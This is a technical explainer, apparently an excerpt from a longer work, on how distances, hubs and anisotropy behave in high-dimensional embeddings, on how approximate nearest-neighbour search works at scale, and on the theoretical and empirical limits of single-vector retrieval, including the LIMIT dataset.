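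This theory therefore supports the thesaurus reading less than it may seem to. It shows that a table of word counts is enough to produce clusters, analogies, circles and taxonomies, so none of these shapes alone requires more than a record of usage. Testing whether a shape affects the model's output requires an intervention. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes two possible results. An edit may change the parent category that a model assigns to something. A stronger result is that the model's other answers change to fit, so that something moved from "bird" to "fish" is also no longer described as having feathers.

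## Theory and measurement: what distance means in hundreds of dimensions

Every claim about neighbours and clusters depends on distances, which behave differently in hundreds of dimensions than in the worked examples so far, which had only a few. Random points are almost equally far apart, a few points can become neighbours of thousands of others, and a model's cosines can depend on a choice of scale that doesn't affect its predictions. Any of these effects can put a word on a list of neighbours for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

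### Concentration of distances

Suppose a computer draws two points at random, taking each coordinate from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between the points is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Each of these terms has mean 2 and variance 8. With d coordinates the mean of the sum is 2d, but the standard deviation is only √(8d), because large and small terms partly cancel out. The spread relative to the mean is therefore

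√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

Suppose two points are drawn at random, with each coordinate taken independently from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of the squared distance between them, divided by its mean, is 0.82 in 3 dimensions and 0.08 in 300. The distance itself averages about 24.5 in 300 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances and found none below 20. Each point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is likely to change which point that is.

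Cosines also concentrate as the dimension rises. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in 3 dimensions and 0.058 in 300. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, simulated the effect on search with 500 artificial points in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the gap between the best match and the others shrank, and small disturbances changed the top result more often. Lopez Fune considers this a danger for search systems.

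The simulated points were unrelated to each other, whereas trained embeddings are supposed to have something in common. Concentration makes the order of unrelated items arbitrary, but related items still stand out, because the same arithmetic makes a high cosine more informative in many dimensions. For random vectors in 300 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is more than eight standard deviations from zero, and the best match among a million would have a cosine of just under 0.3. If "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.8 in a space where unrelated words average 0, chance is not a plausible explanation.

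### When nearest neighbours stay meaningful

Kevin Beyer and colleagues made this precise in 1999, using the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean. If this relative variance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, the farthest point becomes hardly farther away than the nearest. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in 2009, showing that if the relative variance does not shrink to zero, the contrast between near and far remains in a large enough collection. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) builds on both results to explain why search over embeddings works.

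Clusters can keep the relative variance of distances from shrinking toward zero as dimensions are added. Suppose the cluster centres are random Gaussian points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension, and each item is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise of the same variance. Two items in the same cluster differ only by noise, so they are about √(2d) apart, while items in different clusters are about √(4d) apart. In 300 dimensions these distances are 24.5 and 34.6, and their ratio stays at 1.41 however many dimensions there are. But distances within a cluster still concentrate. It is therefore easy to tell which cluster an item belongs to, but the order of its neighbours within the cluster means little unless the cluster has structure of its own.

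Lakshman and colleagues ran two common search programs on a million artificial vectors. As the dimension rose, the programs kept finding the true nearest neighbours when the vectors fell into five clusters, but missed more and more of them when the vectors were pure Gaussian noise. The misses were already noticeable at 32 dimensions.

That last result implies that low intrinsic dimension, a popular explanation for why embeddings escape the problem, is only part of the reason. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions in which the vectors actually vary, as a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. Lakshman and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 60 for language models. The relative spread √(2/d) is 0.32 at 20 dimensions and 0.18 at 60, compared with 0.05 at 768, a common size for embeddings. The larger spread helps, but 32 dimensions of noise were enough to harm search, so embeddings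 must also have clusters or some other structure.

Real text shows more contrast than noise. Lakshman and colleagues measured this in five collections with ColBERT, a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token. Even for the query with the least contrast, the farthest vector was 1.9 to 2.6 times as far away as the nearest, depending on the collection. For a million Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, the ratio would be about 1.25.

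The effective number of dimensions also depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) examined models that take an instruction along with the text. Keeping only the first quarter of the coordinates barely reduced performance. Instructions for classification and clustering produced embeddings with a lower intrinsic dimension than instructions for retrieval and similarity, which require finer distinctions.

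### Hubs

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains how hubs arise among Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, a typical point has a squared length of about 300, and any two points are almost at a right angle as seen from the centre. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is about 300 + 300 = 600, so they are about 24.5 apart. A point slightly nearer the centre, with a squared length of 250, is only about √550, or 23.5, from a typical point. It is therefore about 1 unit closer than usual to nearly every other point. Since distances vary by only about 1, this makes it a nearest neighbour of a great many points. Fewer than one point in fifty is that close to the centre. Antihubs, by contrast, are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point.

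Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs. When Salvy and colleagues spread points evenly over a sphere, so that none was more central than another, the hubs disappeared, even though the dimension was still high. They argue that the more general cause is uneven density, because a point's nearest neighbour tends to lie on the side where points are more crowded. Scaling real embeddings to length 1 puts them on a sphere but does not spread them evenly over it, so hubs can still occur with cosine similarity.

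To measure hubness, researchers count how many other points include a given point in their lists of k nearest neighbours, a number called the point's k-occurrence. They then compute the skewness of these counts, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, with deviations measured in standard deviations. If five points each appear on one list, the skewness is 0. If one point appears on four lists, another on one and the other three on none, the skewness is 1.29. Nielsen and colleagues consider a skewness of 3 already high.

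Figures for search systems vary widely. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 web passages and 6,980 queries, each returning ten passages. When the vector of a single special token represented each passage, 97 per cent of the passages were never returned. Random draws would have left out only about half, given the total of 69,800 results. Averaging each passage's token vectors instead also produced severe hubness.

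*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) found much milder hubs among 100,000 documents embedded with a widely used search model. The typical document in the top 1 per cent reached the top ten for 0.11 per cent of queries, or only about one in 900, against an average of 0.01 per cent. Pathak and Sharma also tested 1,500 general passages, such as glossaries and overviews, which might be expected to be hubs because they are slightly relevant to everything. These were no more hub-like than random documents, so being a hub is poor evidence that a text has a general meaning.

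### Hubs that are good guesses

Language models compute the probability of each next token by comparing a contextual embedding with unembedding vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also looked for hubs in this comparison, treating 1 minus the probability as a distance, so that a context's nearest neighbours are the tokens most likely to follow it. They proved that this distance does not concentrate as the dimension grows, unless the model's probabilities for all tokens become equal in every context.

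Hubs still appeared when the researchers gave five language models 50,000 short contexts from each of three bodies of text. The skewness was above 40 in every case, and for every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 contexts. The top hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break.

These tokens are common in English, so a model that often ranks them highly is guessing well. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. For Pythia on a mixed collection of documents, the k-occurrence of the hubs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with frequency in a collection of books. When Pythia's first choice was a hub, it was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens. This comparison shows that the hubs do no harm, but it doesn't show that hubness improves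 prediction, because common tokens are easier to guess anyway.

The researchers then compared unembedding vectors by Euclidean distance, as someone might do to see which words a model treats as similar. Most of the top hubs were now junk, such as long runs of spaces and a placeholder called "madeupword0000". Their k-occurrence was unrelated to how common they were. In three of the models the distances did not concentrate, so concentration cannot be the only cause of such hubs.

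A list of neighbours therefore depends on what the vectors are compared with, as well as on the vectors themselves. The same unembedding vectors give sensible hubs when the model compares them with a context, but meaningless ones when a researcher compares them with each other. Meaningless neighbours in the researcher's list are not evidence that the model confuses these tokens.

### Shared directions and dominating coordinates

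Many trained models are anisotropic, meaning that their vectors point mostly in similar directions, so unrelated vectors do not have the cosine near 0 expected in the simplest theory. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports averages of 0.059 for word2vec and 0.192 for GloVe, both static embeddings, and 0.997 for contextual embeddings from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A cosine of 0.9, which would be remarkably high in word2vec, would therefore be unusually low in GPT-2.

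An offset shared by all the vectors can raise the average cosine without changing the order of the neighbours. Suppose we start with vectors of length 1 and add to each the same vector of length 3, at a right angle to all of them. A cosine of 0.8 becomes (0.8 + 9) / 10 = 0.98, and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.90.

The other is a coordinate that is large and also varies from item to item. Suppose that the first two coordinates record the topic of a text and the third records something irrelevant:

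- A = (1, 0, 5)
- B = (1, 0, 1)
- C = (0, 1, 5)

A and B have the same topic, but their cosine similarity is only 0.83, while A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so A's nearest neighbour is the wrong one. This can happen when a few dimensions dominate the cosine, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in language models.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, separated the two effects by testing 19 models on seven sets of sentence pairs. In GPT-2, a single coordinate accounted for 41 per cent of the variance. In E5-large, a model trained for search, no coordinate accounted for more than 0.2 per cent, although random pairs had an average cosine of 0.70. Cosine worked well for the ten models without dominating coordinates, such as E5-large, where its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the correct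 labels. For the other nine, the average was only 0.324, and comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised it by about 0.05.

Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions made little difference to cosine's disadvantage. This is good evidence that the dominating directions do harm, but removing them closed only a third of the gap between the two groups. Most of the models with dominating coordinates were plain language models not trained to compare sentences, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

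*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traced the dominating coordinates in the last layer of several language models to a tendency to favour frequent tokens, which the other coordinates can outweigh when a rarer one fits the context. These dominating coordinates help the model predict text, but they interfere when a researcher uses the same vectors to compare meanings.

### Corrections and their costs

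The mildest correction is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every embedding. A similar method removes each embedding's component in the direction of the average. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the average from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and tried the second method on 38 embedding models. Classification clearly improved in 29 and clearly worsened in none. The gains were small, at most 0.7 percentage points in the five models they examined closely. They had also deliberately chosen many models with a large shared component. Both methods make a text's position depend on the collection used to compute the average.

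Whitening goes further by centring the vectors, finding the main directions in which they vary, and rescaling those directions so that all have the same variance. The cosines in the family tree of bird, fish, flower and tree show what can go wrong.

| Treatment | bird and fish | bird and flower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Centring | 0.05 | −0.52 |
| Whitening | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Centring changes the cosines but keeps bird closer to fish. Whitening gives the broad division between animals and plants no more weight than the difference between flower and tree, so bird ends up equally close to everything. This case is extreme because there are almost as many directions as words. The loss is smaller with real embeddings, but full whitening still hurt all five models that Ren and colleagues tested, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

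Whitening brings the average cosine close to 0 even for GPT-2, so a low average doesn't prove that a correction has improved the neighbours. A high average doesn't prove that the neighbours were bad, either. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, reports a median cosine of 0.833 between two arbitrary papers and calls this fatal for methods based on nearest neighbours. Centring, removing one direction and standardising each coordinate brought the median to −0.010. Much of that change could come from removing a shared offset, which would have left the order of the neighbours almost unchanged.

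Local rescaling deals with hubs instead. *MINER* (2026), a study of searching for images with text, uses a common version:

new score = 2 × similarity − (query's average similarity to its k nearest images) − (image's average similarity to its k nearest queries)

Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.70 to a query and an ordinary image has 0.65. The hub is close to many queries, so its average similarity to its nearest queries is 0.68, while the ordinary image's average is 0.50. We can leave out the query's own average because it is the same for both. Doubling each similarity and subtracting the image's average gives the hub 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 and the ordinary image 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.80, so the ordinary image ranks first.

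These hubness corrections require a representative set of queries in advance. *MINER* used all the queries in its test set, which a live search system could not do. Salvy and colleagues add that the work grows with the square of the number of items, so a collection ten times as large takes a hundred times as long. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately planted hubs in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* and found that hubness corrections either reduced retrieval accuracy considerably or gave little protection.

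### When cosine is arbitrary

Training can also leave the cosine similarities between a model's embeddings undetermined. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for simple recommender systems, which use the dot product of a user vector and an item vector to predict how much the user will like the item.

Suppose a model places two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, so they appear unrelated. A user at (2, 1) gets predicted scores of 3 and 1. Stretching the first axis threefold for the films moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and shrinking it threefold for the users moves this one to (2/3, 1). The predicted scores are still 3 and 1, and every other user's scores also stay the same, but the cosine of the two films is now (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the films are similar.

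Whether this freedom exists depends on regularisation, the penalty that training puts on large numbers to avoid overfitting. If the penalty applies only to the predicted scores, any such stretching is allowed. In the most extreme case Steck and colleagues worked out, one permitted stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies separately to the user vectors and the item vectors, stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines may not be the best measure of similarity.

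Their proofs cover linear models, and they only expect similar problems in deep networks. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with one measure and comparing with another. Training that keeps every item vector at length 1 rules out the stretched films, whose vectors have length √10. Many modern text embedding models compute their training objective from vectors of length 1, so this objection to cosine mostly does not apply to them. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because it leaves the cosine between (3, 1) and (3, −1) at 0.8. Comparing the films by dot product does not help either, because stretching changes it from 0 to 8.

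In principle, the objection applies to word2vec. Its predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so one could stretch the word vectors and shrink the context vectors to compensate, without changing the predictions. In practice, both sets of vectors start with small numbers and receive matching corrections, which keeps their scales similar. The problem does not arise in the closed-form theory of word2vec, where each word has the same vector in both roles.

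A language model's output has the same freedom, with contextual embeddings playing the role of users and unembedding vectors the role of films. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from stretching the axes to any reversible linear change. Such a change preserves all the information in the vectors but can alter their cosines. The cosine of two unembedding vectors therefore depends partly on chance in training, so a finding about which tokens are close at the output needs evidence besides the cosine.

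Steck and colleagues suggest comparing predictions instead of embeddings. For the two films, that means listing each film's predicted score from every user and taking the cosine of the two lists. Stretching the axes doesn't change the scores, so the cosine stays the same. Similarly, two words in word2vec can be compared by their dot products with all the context vectors. These dot products approximate the table of co-occurrence statistics that the embeddings compress.

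## Deployed search: how nearest neighbours are found at scale and what they miss

Exact search compares a query with every text in the collection, so it always finds the true nearest neighbours. For 100 million texts, each stored as a vector of 1,024 numbers, this takes about 100 billion (10^11) multiplications per query, and the vectors fill 410 GB at four bytes per number. That is impractical for a busy service, so large systems use approximate methods, which compare the query with only a small part of the collection and sometimes miss a neighbour.

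Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search returns. If exact search returns ten texts and approximate search finds nine of them, recall is 0.9.

### Four ways to avoid comparing everything

Locality-sensitive hashing sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to land in the same one. The version for cosine similarity works like this:

1. Draw 16 random directions.
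2. For each stored vector, note whether its dot product with each direction is positive or negative. The 16 signs form a code, and vectors with the same code share a bucket.
3. Work out the query's code and compare the query only with the vectors in that bucket.
4. Do the same with many more sets of 16 directions, because any one set will usually separate even close neighbours.

Two vectors at an angle θ have the same sign for a random direction with probability 1 − θ/180°. A cosine of 0.8 means an angle of 36.9°, so the probability is 0.795 for one direction and 0.795^16, or 2.6 per cent, for all 16. For two unrelated vectors at a right angle it is only 1 in 65,536. Using more sets raises both the recall and the work:

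| Sets of directions | Chance of finding a neighbour with cosine 0.8 | Share of unrelated vectors compared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 92% | 0.15% |
| 200 | 99% | 0.30% |

The last few per cent of recall are expensive in every approximate method. Here, going from 92 to 99 per cent doubles the work.

Unlike random directions, a partition into cells takes account of where the vectors lie. A clustering program such as k-means chooses, for example, 10,000 centres and assigns each vector to the cell of its nearest centre. The system compares a query with the centres, then with the vectors in the 20 cells whose centres are closest. If the cells are equally full, that is 200,000 vectors, or 0.2 per cent of the collection. The search misses any neighbour in an unsearched cell, even one just across the border. The borders exist to speed up the search and may split a group of similar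 texts, so the cells should not be treated as categories.

Product quantisation saves memory:

1. Cut each vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 blocks of 16.
2. For each of the 64 positions, find 256 typical blocks and number them from 0 to 255.
3. Replace every block with the number of the typical block nearest to it, which takes one byte.
4. When a query arrives, compute the dot product of each of its blocks with the 256 typical blocks for that position, and keep the results in a table. The approximate score of a stored vector is then the sum of 64 entries from the table.

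Each vector now takes 64 bytes, and the collection shrinks from 410 GB to 6.4 GB. Combined with the cells, this compression cuts the work for a query from 100 billion multiplications to about 13 million additions. Because the scores are rough, many systems recompute the best few hundred from the full vectors.

*Ultra-Quantisation* (Connor, Dearle and Claydon, 2025) describes an even cruder form of rounding. It replaces the two-thirds of a vector's numbers that are farthest from zero with 1 or −1, depending on their sign, and sets the rest to 0, so (0.7, −0.1, −0.6) becomes (1, 0, −1). Comparisons became more than 100 times faster in typical settings. The rank correlation with the original distances was as high as 0.96, but only 0.79 for vectors scattered at random in 1,000 dimensions. Even a correlation of 0.96 doesn't guarantee finding the correct ten nearest texts, because the nearest few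 texts' distances from the query may differ by less than the rounding error.

Some models also let a system shorten their vectors, because training puts the most useful information in the first coordinates. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) reports that a Greek search model kept 98.5 per cent of its quality with vectors of 512 numbers, a quarter of the full length, but did worse than keyword search with 128.

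The last method, a layered graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to a few dozen of its neighbours. A random sixteenth of the vectors also appear in a second layer with links of their own, a sixteenth of those in a third, and so on. In a collection of 100 million vectors, the top layer has about six. A search starts there and keeps moving to whichever linked vector is closest to the query. When no link leads any closer, it drops down a layer and continues. Links in the upper layers cover long distances, so a few steps reach the right region. In the bottom layer, the program keeps a list of the best 100 or so candidates found so far and follows the links from each. A longer list raises recall but slows the search. The program misses a neighbour if every path to it runs through points too far from the query to make the list.

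*Hierarchical BM25* (2026) names HNSW and cells with product quantisation as the usual choices, and says mature software for them handles billions of vectors. *Late Interaction*, by trilogyai, says the search company Mixedbread reports a typical response time of about 50 milliseconds with more than a billion documents indexed.

### How "near" comes to mean "relevant"

Even exact search finds only what the embedding model has put near the query. *VecDBLens* (2026) points out that no index can systematically recover a passage if the model places it far from the question it answers. Search researchers also use "recall" to mean the share of relevant texts that a search returns, and the rest of this section uses it that way. Recall at 10 is the share that appears among the first ten results.

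Developers teach a model what to put near what by training it on pairs of texts. Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SPARSEUP*, describe a current recipe. It begins with 665 million loosely matched pairs, most of them a document's title and a passage from the document, and continues with 1.88 million pairs from collections with relevance labels. Training then goes as follows:

1. Run each text through a language model and combine its contextual embeddings into one vector, for example by averaging them.
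2. Compare each query with its own passage and with the passages of all the other queries in the batch. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives every query 999 non-matching passages at no extra cost.
3. Add "hard negatives", passages that resemble an answer without being one. The recipe uses seven per query.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to its own passage, the sum runs over all the passages, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count.

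Suppose the query is about getting red wine out of a carpet. The correct passage has a similarity of 0.6, a passage about red wine on a shirt has 0.5, and one about tax returns has 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the three terms are e^6 = 403, e^5 = 148 and e^1 = 2.7, so the correct passage gets 73 per cent of the total. The loss pushes the query away from each wrong passage in proportion to that passage's share. The shirt passage, which is the hard negative, gets 27 per cent and the tax passage 0.5 per cent, so the hard negative has about 55 times as much influence. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) lists hard negatives among the main improvements to such models, along with pre-training and distillation, in which a model is trained to reproduce the scores of a slower, more accurate one.

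This kind of training changes what distance measures. In word2vec, words are close if they appear in similar contexts, whereas in a search model, texts are close if somebody paired them or if they resemble texts that were paired. "What is the capital of Australia?" should be close to a passage about Canberra and far from "What is the capital of Austria?", even though the two questions have almost the same form and wording.

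### Negation, names and combinations

Opposites tend to get similar word vectors, so *Vector representations of text data in deep learning* (2019) warns that the vectors for "good" and "bad" could be useless for judging whether a review is favourable. Unlike these word vectors, a search model's contextual embeddings can register a "not". But excluding something from a search is a logical operation, and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes queries with logical operations among the known weaknesses of search with one vector per text.

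A two-dimensional example shows why queries that exclude something are difficult. Suppose the first coordinate represents hotels and the second represents swimming pools. A page about a hotel with a pool is at (1, 1), and a page about a hotel without a pool that never mentions one is at (1, 0). If the model records only the topics of the query "hotel without a pool", it places the query at (1, 1), where the cosine is 1 with the wrong page and 0.71 with the right one. A query at (1, −1) would have cosines of 0 and 0.71, so the space can represent the exclusion. But the model has to learn to reverse a coordinate when a query contains "without", and it seldom learns this from titles paired with their own passages. A page stating that the hotel has no pool is even harder to handle, because pools are one of its topics. Keyword search doesn't help, because it ranks pages higher for containing "pool".

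Keyword search does much better than embedding search on exact names and numbers. The standard formula, BM25, gives each word of the query a weight of about log((N − n)/n), where n of the N documents contain the word. In a collection of 50,000 documents, a word found in two of them has a weight of about 10, and a word found in 10,000 has a weight of 1.4, so a rare surname or part number decides the ranking. An embedding model has no such rule, and it may break a rare name into tokens that it shares with other names. S and colleagues measured the angles between phrases in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small search model. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33° apart, a cosine of 0.84, while "feta cheese" and "wrestling" had a cosine of 0.48. Placing the two teas so close together suits someone browsing drinks, but it doesn't help someone who wants iced tea.

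Because keyword and embedding search fail on different queries, many systems run both. One way to merge the results is to score each document by adding up 1/(60 + rank) over the two lists. A document ranked third on both lists scores 0.0317, which beats the 0.0307 for a document ranked first on one and tenth on the other. In the Greek tests, a combined system scored 0.680 in the specialist fields for which its developers had trained the embedding model. The embedding model alone scored 0.667 and BM25 0.585.

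Queries that combine conditions can fail for a different reason. Suppose a shopper wants something red or blue that is also wool or cotton. If red, blue, wool and cotton each have their own coordinate, in that order, the query can be represented by their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). A red wool scarf is at (1, 0, 1, 0), and a red and blue nylon scarf is at (1, 1, 0, 0). Both have a dot product of 2 with the query, but only the wool scarf meets the shopper's conditions.

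Multi-vector models avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each token. They find the best match in the document for each query vector, then add or average the match scores. With one query vector for colour and one for material, the wool scarf scores 1 + 1 and the nylon scarf 1 + 0. A better-designed single vector could handle four properties. But Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for one family of such tasks, the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially.

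They also built a search test with 50,000 products, many of which meet all but a few of the shopper's conditions. Multi-vector models found two to ten times as many of the right products as single-vector models did, and about twice as many after training on the task. The gap remained in Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of representation from the same underlying network, so differences between networks cannot explain it.

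Large collections make all these errors worse. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant texts roughly follow a bell curve. If the right text scores 3 standard deviations above their average, each irrelevant text has about 1 chance in 740 of beating it. In a collection of 46, an irrelevant text will rarely rank above the right one, but in a collection of 50,000 about 67 will. When S and colleagues added a million general web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20 per cent. *As We May Search* (2026) reports a smaller decline with exact search. Its measure of how high the right texts rank fell from 0.990 to 0.910 as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents.

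The added texts do most harm when they are about a neighbouring topic. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) gives the example of film noir in a collection full of ordinary crime films. In its mathematical model, the right text comes first with probability e^(−m), where m is the average number of other texts that lie closer to the query. If m is 0.1, the search succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With ten times as many crime films, m rises to 1 and success falls to 37 per cent, although the film noir texts are unchanged.

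### The bound from dimension

The best-known criticism of single-vector search concerns whether the embedding space has enough dimensions. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many a system needs if users may want any combination of documents. Existing tests cover very few of these combinations. For example, one collection of 325,000 documents has about 7 × 10^91 possible sets of 20 documents, but its test contains 3,357 queries.

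Suppose there are n documents and every set of k of them must be the correct answer to some query. All vectors have length 1, and each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. The current version of the paper derives a bound in four steps:

1. Take two queries with different answer sets. Some document i belongs only to the first set, and some document j only to the second.
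2. The first query scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the second scores j above i by at least 2γ. So the difference between the two query vectors, multiplied by the difference between the two document vectors, is at least 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls.

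The number of possible answer sets, written C(n, k), cannot exceed that, which gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider about standard, embeddings of a billion documents need at least 17 dimensions for a search to be able to return every possible pair, 81 for every set of 10, 713 for every set of 100, and 6,177 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 dimensions, so the bound rules out returning every possible set of 1,000 but not every possible set of 100 or fewer.

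The number of dimensions the formula gives is also only a minimum. To see what training can achieve, Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and adjusted the query and document vectors directly, using the correct answers. With k = 2, they added documents until the vectors could no longer retrieve every pair. Twelve dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, where the formula requires only 3. From experiments with up to 45 dimensions, they extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs of about 4 million documents, and 4,096 for about 250 million.

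That extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the widest possible gap between relevant and irrelevant documents needs only about a constant times k log(n/k) dimensions. For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies this number of dimensions by 1.6. They also found that a different training loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues had used. The extrapolated figures therefore probably reflect that earlier loss more than how much a space can hold.

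The bound in the first version of the paper didn't require a gap, and S and colleagues showed that without one, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough. For k = 1, put document number j at (1, j, j²) and use (−8.75, 6, −1) as the query for document 3. Documents 2, 3 and 4 then score −0.75, 0.25 and −0.75, and every other document scores lower still. The same method works for any document in a collection of any size. It is useless in practice, because for document number 1,000,000 the gap shrinks to about 10^−24 once the vectors have length 1, and computers don't store embeddings that precisely. A theory of this kind therefore has to specify a gap.

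### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to express the problem in plain English. It contains 50,000 short profiles, each listing nearly 50 things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles belong to the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those people. A small version contains only those 46 profiles.

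The table shows recall in per cent for three single-vector models (Qwen3 Embed, Gemini Embed and Promptriever), the multi-vector GTE-ModernColBERT, and BM25. Guessing would score 4.3 in the first column.

| Model | Small version, top 2 | Full version, top 2 | Full version, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embed | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
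| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

Scores mostly rose with the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts. But these models have thousands of dimensions, and 12 were enough for the 46 profiles when Weller and colleagues set the vectors directly. The bound therefore cannot explain the failures on LIMIT, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses.

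The models may have done badly because the profiles were unfamiliar, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Weller and colleagues tested this by training a model on similar profiles with different attributes, but recall at 10 rose only from almost nothing to at most 2.8 per cent. Training on the test queries themselves raised it to nearly 100 per cent, so the model could memorise the answers but did not learn the general task.

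### Replies and better scores

S and colleagues got a much larger improvement from training, which raised recall at 10 from about 1 per cent to 40 per cent, and concluded that unfamiliarity was a major cause after all. They had split LIMIT's own queries at random into training and test halves, but the same 46 people are the answers to both. A model that had learned only to put those 46 profiles first, in random order, would have a recall at 10 of 22 per cent and a recall at 50 of 100 per cent. The trained model also reached 100 per cent at 50, so about half of its gain at 10 could come from learning to rank those 46 first. Training on queries that each named two attributes gave a higher recall at 10, of 57 per cent. Both kinds of training made ordinary web search worse. Recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection, fell from 63 per cent to 38 and 23 per cent.

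Another test in the same paper replaced the attributes with dissimilar single-token nouns to check whether the wording caused the errors. The multi-vector model's recall at 2 rose from 27 to 97 per cent, while the single-vector model's recall at 10 rose only from 1 to 3 per cent. Awkward phrases like "iced tea" therefore account for most of the multi-vector model's errors but very few of the single-vector model's.

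Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, blame missed documents on the step that turns a query into a vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known correct documents to search for a query vector that would rank them first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors achieved at least 95 per cent recall, while trained models rarely exceeded 50 per cent on new queries. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned the training queries perfectly but scored only 6.8 per cent on new ones, barely better than guessing among the 46 documents.

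This result shows that the geometry isn't at fault, but it doesn't show that the document vectors contain the right information. Random vectors would pass the same test, because in 768 dimensions the midpoint of two random vectors has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, while the best match among 50,000 others would be below 0.2. The models lack a rule that maps a new query to the right place. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could represent such a rule perfectly, but standard training methods would need exponentially many steps to find it.

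By 2026, some embedding models did well on LIMIT. Mixedbread's *Beyond the Limit* reports that Wholembed v3, a multi-vector model released in March, reached a recall at 100 of 98.0 per cent, compared with 93.6 for BM25. Recent single-vector models from OpenAI, Cohere, Google and Voyage scored between 5 and 9 per cent in the same comparison. Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned multi-vector model scored 99.8 per cent on new queries, even with only the top two results counted.

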